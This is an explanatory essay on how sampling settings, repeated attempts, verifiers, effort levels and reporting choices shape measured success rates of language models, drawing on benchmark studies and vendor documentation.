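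*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses "sharpening" for training that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k for large *k* unchanged or lower, and "expansion" for training that raises both. In its experiments, reinforcement learning sharpened models that had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to an earlier version. However, a *k* of 32 may be too small to establish expansion, since some of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested overtook their RL-trained versions only when *k* was in the hundreds.

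The training rarely produces anything wholly new, partly because a problem on which every attempt fails provides no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Other recent work supports Yue and colleagues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the models' internals and concludes that the training changes the distribution of outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the training can erase rare correct solutions that a search with many attempts would have found. It recommends reporting which problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does, as well as the final score.

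On the best evidence, this training mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, sometimes adds new ones, and often does both at once. The base model may be better for someone who can run 1,000 attempts and recognise a good one, but the trained model is better for almost everyone else.

### Every wording and every run

So far the attempts have differed only in the sampler's random draws. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, varied the wording of the question instead. They had a model write several versions of each question, discarded near-copies, and used two further methods to check that the meaning hadn't changed. The 13 models they tested always picked their top-scoring token, so differences between answers came from the wording.

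When a question is asked in several wordings, a model can be scored on the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. These correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of runs. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wording. It answered 85.7% of the questions correctly in at least one wording and 58.5% in all of them. For the much smaller Qwen-3 4B, the three figures were 35.7%, 63.0% and 16.9%.

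An average score can stay the same even when results on individual questions change. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and with each question's most common result across wordings, yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues treat the any-wording score as a measure of knowledge that a model contains but doesn't reliably retrieve. The guessing objection applies here too, because each new wording is another chance to be right by luck. Adding wordings can only raise the any-wording score and lower the every-wording score, so neither score means much unless the tester reports how many wordings were used.

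They also tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models reword a question before answering it. On a test of obscure facts, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. A user who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones would be worse off.

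*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated runs with varied questions. The benchmark, which Google published in November, has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed at all within a family, and family pass^4 measures whether it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and related versions.

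The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, and the highest was 92.4%. Among the 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that the paper compares in detail, family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

A model with a high success rate on single attempts can still have a substantial chance of failing at least once in many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be 89%, and the chance of 16 would be 61%. But the failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text.

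The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues wrote an original question for each family and kept it only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would seem absurd to the public. The scores are good evidence that leading models still have such weak spots, but they don't show how often an ordinary user will run into one.

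### What a verifier changes

A verifier is a person or program that can tell a successful output from a failed one. With a perfect verifier, a user can keep running a model until an output succeeds, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000. Without a verifier, the user can't tell which of 1,000 outputs is right, if any, and picking one at random gives the same one-in-a-thousand chance as a single run.

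Mathematicians have an unusually good verifier in the proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is justified. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl imagines receiving a letter from a stranger with a supposed proof. She would have to spend hours checking each line. If the stranger had written it in a proof assistant's language, she would only need to make sure she understood the theorem's statement.

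In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language that a proof assistant can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We can accept the result without knowing how many attempts failed, and the proof would be just as good if Claude had only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it again.

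Kelly and colleagues open their paper by contrasting the machine-checked proof of a more general version of the hypothesis with the simple tasks that models still get wrong. Both results are possible because pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can be high even when pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is low. Pass@k suits the search for a proof, which needs only one success that someone can check. Pass^k is the better measure for a model that reads labels in a warehouse, because it has to be right every time, usually with nobody checking.

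Most verifiers make mistakes, and these matter more when successes are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every good output and also 1% of bad ones. If *p* is 30%, about 98% of the outputs it accepts are good. If *p* is one in a thousand, only 9% are, because the bad outputs it accepts outnumber the good ones ten to one. Making more attempts doesn't help, because the expected proportion stays the same.

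Users without a verifier sometimes take a vote, running the model many times and choosing the most common answer. This works well if the model is right in 30% of runs and its wrong answers are all different. But if the same wrong answer appears in 40% of runs, a large enough vote will almost always choose it. Riehl describes a similar case from her own field, in which every model she asked made the same subtle error about infinite-dimensional categories.

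In some tasks, the result itself shows whether an attempt succeeded. Someone who attacks a computer network can see whether they have gained control of it, which is a reason to measure the danger from Mythos Preview by pass@10. But the 97% figure assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. A real network, unlike AISI's simulation, may have defenders who notice the first attempt and block the second. Such defenders would be little protection against an attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly defended networks.

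### Attempts that nobody reports

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that their models had earned gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by solving five of its six problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician and former gold medallist, responded that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results. He argued that it is therefore a mistake to think of a task as simply within or beyond the ability of current AI.

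*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces Tao's list of hypothetical rule changes for the human teams, each of which has six students and an adult leader. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let them use computers and textbooks, let them work together, or steer them away from dead ends. The leader might also collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might miss a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold.

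Suppose each of six students has a 30% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the other students and problems. One student has a 0.24% chance of solving five particular problems. If the leader can recognise a correct solution and submits only the team's best solution to each problem, the team has an 88% chance on each problem and a 53% chance on all five, even though the students' ability hasn't changed.

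Tao also gave the example of a tool that uses $1,000 of computing on each attempt at an Olympiad problem and succeeds 20% of the time, so that a solution costs $5,000 on average. A company that reported only the successful attempts would make the cost look like $1,000. The cost also varies widely, since there is an 11% chance that the first ten attempts all fail, at a cost of $10,000. Checking the solutions adds to the cost. Tao noted that the cost could be higher still if failures are correlated across attempts. In the extreme case, a tool that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others costs $1,000 for each problem it can solve, and it can't solve the rest however much is spent.

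Companies and researchers have little reason to publish their failures. In another post, Tao calls this underreporting one of the biggest biases in estimates of how often AI tools succeed, because people who make no progress on an open problem seldom say so, and the few who report it get less attention. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new proofs with versions that a computer could check, so their correctness wasn't in doubt. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If there were none, each proof cost $2,000, but if there were 90, each cost $20,000 and the success rate was 10%.

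Tao's point is about comparisons and is weaker as a reason to dismiss the results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that it is fair to count parallel attempts because AI systems can run many of them in real use. The post adds that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of Tao's advantages. This is right, because pass@6 is close to zero when *p* is close to zero. A large number of attempts can turn a small chance into a good one, but a success at *k* = 1,000 still shows that the chance wasn't negligible.

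### Better reliability or a new capability

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a different reason for caution about the gold medals, which is that the five problems the models solved were unusually easy for the contest. A coach of the American team rated them from 5 to 25 on a difficulty scale where 50 is about as hard as problems get. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. Epoch AI concludes that the medals showed better reliability but no new capability.

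The reliability was an achievement. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps, although no program could check proofs written in ordinary language. Models already on sale had done much worse with more chances. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the problems in an outside test that took the best of four answers. It wrote 32 drafts for each answer and chose between them in a knockout tournament, for a total of 128 drafts per problem.

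That test also shows that a "single attempt" can contain many attempts. Google's gold-medal system explored several solutions in parallel before it submitted one. If the set-up includes this search, the whole search is one trial, and its success rate is a pass@1. If we count each line of reasoning as a trial, the system made many attempts and had a good method for choosing between them. Either description is fair, but a comparison between two systems has to use the same one for both.

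Epoch AI's distinction is useful for single problems but less clear for tasks with several parts, where gains on each part multiply, as in the five-step example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Winning gold is such a task. If a model's success rate on each of the five problems rises from 10% to 95%, its chance of solving all five rises from 1 in 100,000 to 77%.

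## How temperature, truncation and effort change the success rate

Sampling settings can change a model's success rate as much as training can, without any change to the weights.

Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model must produce the right token at every one. Each step has two candidate tokens, and the right one's logit is 3 higher. At temperature 1, the model picks the right token 95.3% of the time, so it completes the task with probability 0.953²⁰, or 38%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effective gap between the logits, which raises the success rate to 99.75% per step and 95% for the whole task. At temperature 2, the rates are 82% and 2%.

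Suppose a different task depends on a single step, where the right token's logit is 1 lower than the wrong token's. At temperature 1, the model succeeds 27% of the time. At 0.5 it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 0 it never succeeds, because the sampler always picks the token with the higher logit. A low temperature also makes repeated attempts less useful.

| Temperature | Twenty steps, right token 3 logits ahead | One step, right token 1 logit behind | The same single step, at least one success in ten (pass@10) |
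|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 12% | 72% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 96% |
| 2 | 2% | 38% | 99% |

No temperature is neutral between these tasks, not even temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, or temperature 0, which removes chance from the draw. A tester who used temperature 0 would report that the model always does the first task and can't do the second. At temperature 2, the model nearly always fails the first and often manages the second.

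Many real tasks probably combine both easy and hard steps. A task with the twenty easy steps and the hard one has a success rate of zero at temperature 0, about 15% at 0.7, 10% at 1 and below 1% at 2.

### Success rates for single questions

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found both of these patterns in real models. They tested four open models, the largest with 20 billion weights, on programming, mathematics and puzzles about what characters think other characters believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2.

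For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose, or started at zero, climbed to a single peak and then fell. At temperature 0, the model always gives the same answer, apart from rounding effects, so its success rate is either 100% or zero. At very high temperatures, its output approaches random tokens, which are almost never right. The single peak in between is an empirical finding about these models, since nothing guarantees it.

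On some questions, the success rate peaks just above temperature 0. The model's top-scoring answer is wrong, but a little randomness is enough to reach the right one, and the question is fairly easy from then on. The model would score zero on such a question in a test with greedy sampling.

The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets. With 100 attempts, a model solves very easy questions at any sensible temperature and almost never solves very hard ones, so temperature matters mainly for questions that take roughly 100 attempts. Orly and colleagues found that the average best temperature changes with the difficulty of the question. A tester who reports pass@1 and pass@100 at one temperature has therefore probably not used the best temperature for both.

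### What an average can hide

Studies that look only at average scores often find that temperature has little effect. Renze and Guven (2024), cited in La Rosa's *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference on multiple-choice problems. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 right answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.4, 50 at 0.7 and 46 at 1.0. It describes this as a peak at moderate temperatures, but those scores are only one answer higher than the score at 0. The drop at 1.0 is also smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is nearly four percentage points.

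As with changes of wording, the average success rate can stay flat while the rates on individual questions change a great deal. For example, suppose two questions each depend on one step, and the right token leads by 1 logit in the first and trails by 1 in the second. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the first question's success rate from 88% to 73% and raises the second's from 12% to 27%. The average is exactly 50% at every temperature, but average pass@10 rises from 50% near temperature 0 to 86% at 0.5 and 98% at 1.

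In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four small Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, drawing 1,024 samples per question at each setting above 0. For the model with 4 billion weights, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature on all five benchmarks. But which hard questions it solved at least once depended on the temperature. Across the four models, the pooled samples from all temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more of the questions than 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6.

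Pooling also gave the models about twelve times as many attempts. To check whether this explained the gain, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature for the 2025 AIME competition. The extra samples produced some new right answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and classified those answers as lucky guesses. Spreading samples over several temperatures solved two more of the competition's 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

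They conclude that some hard questions are solvable only at particular temperatures. That is too strong, since without truncation every output has some probability at any temperature above 0. The evidence on single questions is also thin. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its chance of success were the same at both temperatures, two successes would both fall at 0.7 a quarter of the time.

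Later work by Orly and colleagues suggests that mixing temperatures has a limited benefit. They calculated the best mix for each number of attempts. It beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned the single temperature to the number of attempts.

They explain this with a simplified case in which two questions have different best temperatures. Suppose each question has a 2% success rate at its own best temperature, almost none at the other's, and 1.2% at a compromise between them. If 100 attempts per question are split evenly between the two best temperatures, each question gets 50 useful attempts and a 64% chance of at least one success. If all 100 use the compromise temperature, the chance is 70%. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than about half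 the rate at the best one.

Temperature also matters to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, the trained model stayed ahead however many samples the base model drew. When the base model could use temperatures from 0 to 1.4, each model failed on three of the AIME problems, and two of those were problems both models failed. This comparison favours the base model, because the trained model ran only at temperature 1.4, but it shows that a base model's results at one temperature can understate what it can sometimes solve.

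### Runs that fall apart and runs that loop

Above temperature 1, average scores can drop sharply. La Rosa tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion weights at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using 50 questions from each of two benchmarks and three runs per question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions, six models scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower at 1.3 than at 0.7. The other seven lost at most 10 points.

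At the higher temperature, the share of runs that hit the token limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points for the six fragile models, but they didn't give more wrong answers. For three of the six, the runs that finished were about as accurate as greedy sampling on the same questions, so the higher temperature lowered their success rate mainly by keeping them from reaching an answer.

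Raising the temperature hurts accuracy more when answers are longer, as the twenty-step task would suggest. Answers to MMLU-Pro were about twice as long as answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On GSM8K, two models lost heavily and the others lost at most 12 points. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three of the models, each one's accuracy collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K.

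Later training also affects how many points a model loses. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, but Hermes-3-8B, which a different developer trained from the same base model, lost 19. The study doesn't identify which part of the training caused the difference, and the margins of error are wide because each benchmark had 50 questions.

Smaller declines can appear below temperature 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Models that answered without reasoning first generally did worse as the temperature rose, and the largest drop was from 54% to 42%. One model, gpt-oss:20b, did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first. The paper treats this as the usual pattern for reasoning models, but La Rosa's one spot check found the opposite, with Qwen3-8B losing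 10 points on 25 questions when it reasoned first. Neither result is enough to establish a general rule.

Greedy sampling can fail by repeating the same text until the run hits its limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models whose weights have been compressed to about two bits each. With greedy sampling, the compressed Qwen3-32B got 60.6% of its answers right, and 28.8% of its runs fell into loops. At temperature 0.6, accuracy rose to 65.0%, with fewer loops and shorter answers. Temperature made little difference for the compressed Qwen3-8B, which scored only 16 to 17% at either setting, with almost all of its runs looping or running out of tokens.

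Whether greedy sampling beats random sampling therefore depends on the model. According to La Rosa, *The Good, the Bad, and the Greedy*, an earlier comparison by Song and others, found the same for reasoning benchmarks.

### When truncation helps

Truncation can restore much of the success rate lost to a high temperature. In the twenty-step task at temperature 1, the right token has a probability of 95.3%, which alone is enough to reach a top-p limit of 0.95. The sampler therefore drops the wrong token at every step, and the success rate rises from 38% to 100%. At temperature 2, the right token has a probability of only 82%, so the sampler keeps both tokens and the success rate stays at 2%.

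That assumes the software applies the temperature first. If it truncates first, it removes the wrong token while the right one still has a probability of 95.3%, and the task then succeeds at any temperature. Two programs with the same temperature and top-p limit can therefore have success rates of 2% and 100%. Truncation lowers the success rate when it removes the right token.

Measured differences at ordinary temperatures are much smaller. La Rosa compared plain sampling with top-k, top-p and two newer methods, min-p and top-nσ. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, and top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are close enough to the highest one. On six models that held their accuracy, none of the truncation methods clearly helped at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, though a gain of up to 9 points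 is consistent with the data. Reversing the order of temperature and truncation changed scores by at most 4 points.

At temperature 1.3, every method raised the accuracy of the four fragile models La Rosa tried it on. On each benchmark, the best method brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. This slightly overstates the recovery, because La Rosa identified the best method after seeing the results.

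Developers of new truncation methods often demonstrate them at temperatures where plain sampling has already failed. Min-p and top-nσ became known for their results at temperatures of 1.5 to 3. *p-less Sampling* (2025) introduces a method that sets the cutoff from the shape of the distribution at each step. In tests on a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, p-less sampling generally held up at temperatures as high as 2.0, where most other methods did much worse. On one benchmark, a variant of it had its best score, 67.2%, at 2.0. These gains are real, but someone who runs a stable model at temperature 0.7 shouldn't expect them.

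### Why temperature 0 still varies

Using temperature 0 doesn't reliably avoid these problems, because rounding can still change the output, as it did in the answers about Richard Feynman.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that rounding differs between runs mainly because the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, varies. If a server has few requests, it may split one long sum among several processors to keep them busy. If it has many, each processor can handle a whole sum alone. Splitting a sum changes the order in which the numbers are added, which can change the rounding. A popular explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. This is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives identical results. The server would repeat its outputs exactly if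 it received the same requests together, but users can't control what other people send.

When two tokens are nearly tied, small differences between runs can change which one greedy sampling picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run favoured "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and another run of the same question favoured "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs chose different words, and the rest of the answer changed as a result.

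Researchers ran four models with greedy sampling on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three of the 30 problems. The length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about one point, partly because changes on individual problems tend to cancel out. Models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than two points on the AIME. With 32-bit numbers, which round far more finely, the AIME scores didn't vary.

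The effect also appears in other measurements, but its size varies. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and a model's answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, or 2.5%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and others in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by more than ten percentage points between repeated runs of the same test.

So a single greedy run is still one trial. For a question with a near tie, the success probability at temperature 0 can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with the randomness coming from other users' traffic. Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several times at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars, or doing a single greedy run in 32-bit arithmetic.

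Operators can also make the order of additions independent of the batch. For example, the software can divide a sum of 1,000 numbers into three blocks of 256 and one of 232 every time, however busy the server is. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, this kind of fix raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer it as an option. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of eleven needed repeatable output, the speed of the whole batch fell by 56%, and suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly keep the option for debugging and verification.

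Making output repeatable slows models down less than it used to. Xin and colleagues measured delays per token of 1.67 to 10.3 times normal with the built-in options, but only 1.04 to 1.17 times with their own system. Repeatable output is useful for checking someone else's result, but it doesn't make a greedy score more representative. When two tokens are nearly tied, the model will choose the same one every time, and the order of additions may decide whether it is the right one.

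### Effort and token budgets

Temperature and truncation affect only how the sampler draws tokens. Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which affects how long they work. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the software sends the effort level to the model along with the prompt, and that the model learned during training how to behave at each level. In its example, high effort uses about seven times as many tokens as low effort on the same prompt.

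Changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely. In the single-step task, the right token isn't the most likely one, so no temperature gives it more than a 50% chance. More effort can help because the right token may become the most likely one if the model first writes out more reasoning.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine benchmarks into a single index. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1*, that Anthropic model scored 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max, the top level. Low effort cost $4.47 per task, and the most expensive setting cost 2.9 times as much. Most of the benefit came before the top level. On an earlier version of the index, whose scores aren't comparable, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured scores from 58 to 66, with 65 at xhigh. Max effort cost over a third more per task than xhigh. Output tokens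 rose elevenfold from the lowest level to the highest.

The effect can be larger on long professional tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the effort levels of Claude Opus 5 spanned 407 Elo points on a test of such tasks, while token use varied about eightfold. On the usual Elo scale, a 407-point gap means that the stronger setting would win about 91% of head-to-head comparisons with the weaker one.

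More effort doesn't always help. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 to say that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max. Scores in the same table can also come from different effort levels. Anthropic's benchmark table for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, normally gives scores at the highest effort available but marks exceptions, such as 41.3% on paid freelance projects at high effort.

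In a tutorial, Anthropic says that lowering effort leaves a model's core capabilities intact and only reduces the time it spends planning, exploring and checking. That is reasonable if "can" refers to what the weights make possible under some settings, as it does in Harding and Sharadin's account. But a customer whose application always runs at low effort gets the low-effort success rate, and for that customer, being able to do the job includes planning and checking.

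Unlike effort, a token budget ends a run that goes on too long. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens per MMLU-Pro question. Even at temperature 0.7, Olmo-3-7B hit that limit in 47% of runs and Qwen3.5-9B in 29%. La Rosa had another model label a sample of runs that hit the limit, taken from four models other than these two. For Llama-3.1-8B, all the sampled runs at 0.7 were still coherent, and all those at 1.3 had turned into nonsense. A larger budget might turn some of the coherent runs into successes, but it would do little for the nonsensical ones.

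Raising the effort without raising the budget can lower the success rate, because more runs may hit the limit before they reach an answer.

When the total token budget is fixed, more effort per attempt means fewer attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time at high effort and 30% at low effort, and high effort uses seven times as many tokens. With the tokens needed for one high-effort run, a user could make seven low-effort runs and have a 92% chance of at least one success. The seven runs are the better choice for someone with a verifier, as long as the low-effort success rate is above about 21%. Without a verifier, the single high-effort run is much better.

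## Who chooses the settings, and what a capability claim then describes

A model's success rate depends on its sampling settings, effort level and budget, and usually no single person chooses all of them. When a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the developer that trained the model, the provider that runs it, the shop (the operator) and the customer who types a question each choose part of the set-up. Anyone who tests the chatbot makes further choices.

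| Who | What they choose |
|---|---|
| Developer | The training, the recommended sampling settings, and how the model behaves at each effort level |
| Provider | The default settings, and which of them other people may change |
| Operator | The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools, the effort level and the token limit |
| Evaluator | The tasks, the number of trials, the budget and the success rule |
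| User | The question, its wording, and whether to try again |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic develops its Claude models and runs them for customers, though Amazon and Google also offer them. An evaluator who tests a model directly has to make the operator's choices too.

### Defaults and locked settings

In February 2025, Anthropic changed the default temperature in its Console, a website where developers try out prompts, from 0 to 1. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), this matched the default in its API, which other programs use to access the model. Before the change, a developer who kept both defaults would have tested a prompt with greedy sampling but released a product that ran at temperature 1.

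That May, Anthropic lowered the API's default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models, to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. Even this small change could matter in a long answer. Suppose that at every step the sensible tokens have a total probability of 99.5%, and thousands of equally unlikely bad tokens share the other 0.5%. The sampler drops every bad token at a limit of 0.99, but keeps about four-fifths of them at 0.999, which gives a 500-token answer a 13% chance of avoiding them all.

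Developers could still set top-p back to 0.999, but Anthropic has since removed that option from newer models. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a custom temperature or a custom top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026, accepts neither. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that this and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide the model, and adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

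Some older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept custom values, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that text generated with them may lack the watermark that identifies it as Claude's. This suggests that the watermark depends on the sampler. If so, a provider may adjust sampling for reasons unrelated to the user's task.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Luna offers that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so customers can't adjust the sampler of either. OpenAI had similar limits before Anthropic did. The forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* includes a table of OpenAI models going back to o3-mini, from January 2025, which shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. The GPT-6 restriction also covers token probabilities,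 so while the model is reasoning, an outside tester can't follow Miller's recommendation to read the probability of the right answer directly when answers are a single token.

Google first advised against custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. Its *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* explains that the company optimised the reasoning of its Gemini 3 models for the default settings. Google then deprecated the three parameters on 21 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that model ignores custom values, and Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature …*, says future Gemini models will return an error instead. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling "determinism" with the thinking level and a fixed output format, but Schmalbach points out that Google doesn't claim such substitutes reproduce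 the effect of the old settings.

Evaluators would be better off if the API returned an error instead of silently ignoring the temperature they set. Suppose a tester runs Gemini 3.6 Flash at what she thinks are temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Every request succeeds, but Google's own setting applies to all of them. She may conclude that temperature doesn't affect this model, or she may mistake chance differences between runs for an effect of temperature. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings differ by at least five points about half the time.

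Resellers can cause the same problem. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a custom temperature for Opus 4.7 but silently ignores it. Anthropic's own API would reject the request. A published score labelled "temperature 0" may therefore come from a model that ran at another temperature.

### What operators change

Users often don't know what settings an operator has chosen. When Opus 4.7 failed for a user of the coding tool Cursor, the company explained in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that Cursor was still sending a temperature with requests through Amazon's Bedrock service. Without the error, the user might never have learned that Cursor was setting one.

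System prompts also affect the success rate. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, set-ups with shorter system prompts scored roughly 10 to 15% higher and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that results will vary with the work. Even so, the instructions an operator adds to improve a model's performance may reduce it.

Operators can also change a set-up without meaning to. Claude Opus 4.8 reasons before it answers only if the request turns reasoning on, while Claude Opus 5 reasons by default. If an operator changes only the model's name in a program and the success rate rises, the cause could be the new weights, the added reasoning or both. The rate could also fall, because the token limit covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and a limit that was high enough for Opus 4.8 may be too low for Opus 5.

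The same setting can mean different things for different models. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic changed how many tokens each effort level uses, and it advises operators to test the levels again. Opus 4.7 also introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which can produce about 35% more tokens from the same text. In that case, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows only as much text as about 74,000 tokens did before.

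A token budget can also take two forms. Anthropic offers a hard limit that is not shown to the model and an advisory one with a countdown that the model can use to pace itself. A model may skip some checks to finish within the advisory budget, but with only the hard limit it may do every check and be cut off before it answers.

Safety filters block some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5, and operators can have those requests sent to Opus 4.8 automatically. A security test run this way would measure the two models together.

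### The Grok 3 chart

An evaluator's choices can reverse a comparison between models. In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that year's AIME mathematics competition. Two Grok 3 reasoning models appeared to beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI employees objected that the highest Grok scores came from giving 64 answers to each problem and taking the most common one, while the chart showed o3-mini's score only for single answers. On single answers, both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those compared only OpenAI's own models.

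Voting can easily change a model's rank by this much. Suppose a model always solves 15 of 30 problems. It solves each of another nine in 40% of runs, with its wrong answers scattered, and each of the last six in only 5% of runs, usually giving the same wrong answer. Its average score on single answers is 63%. If the most common of 64 answers to each problem were scored instead, the model would almost always get the nine right and the last six wrong, for a score of about 80%.

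Both companies' scores can be accurate even though the comparison is unfair. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the prompt that suits it best, whereas HELM, a large evaluation project, gave every model the same prompts. But their approach doesn't justify xAI's chart, because taking a vote over 64 answers might have helped o3-mini too. A reasonable compromise is to let the prompts differ but allow each model the same number of answers per question.

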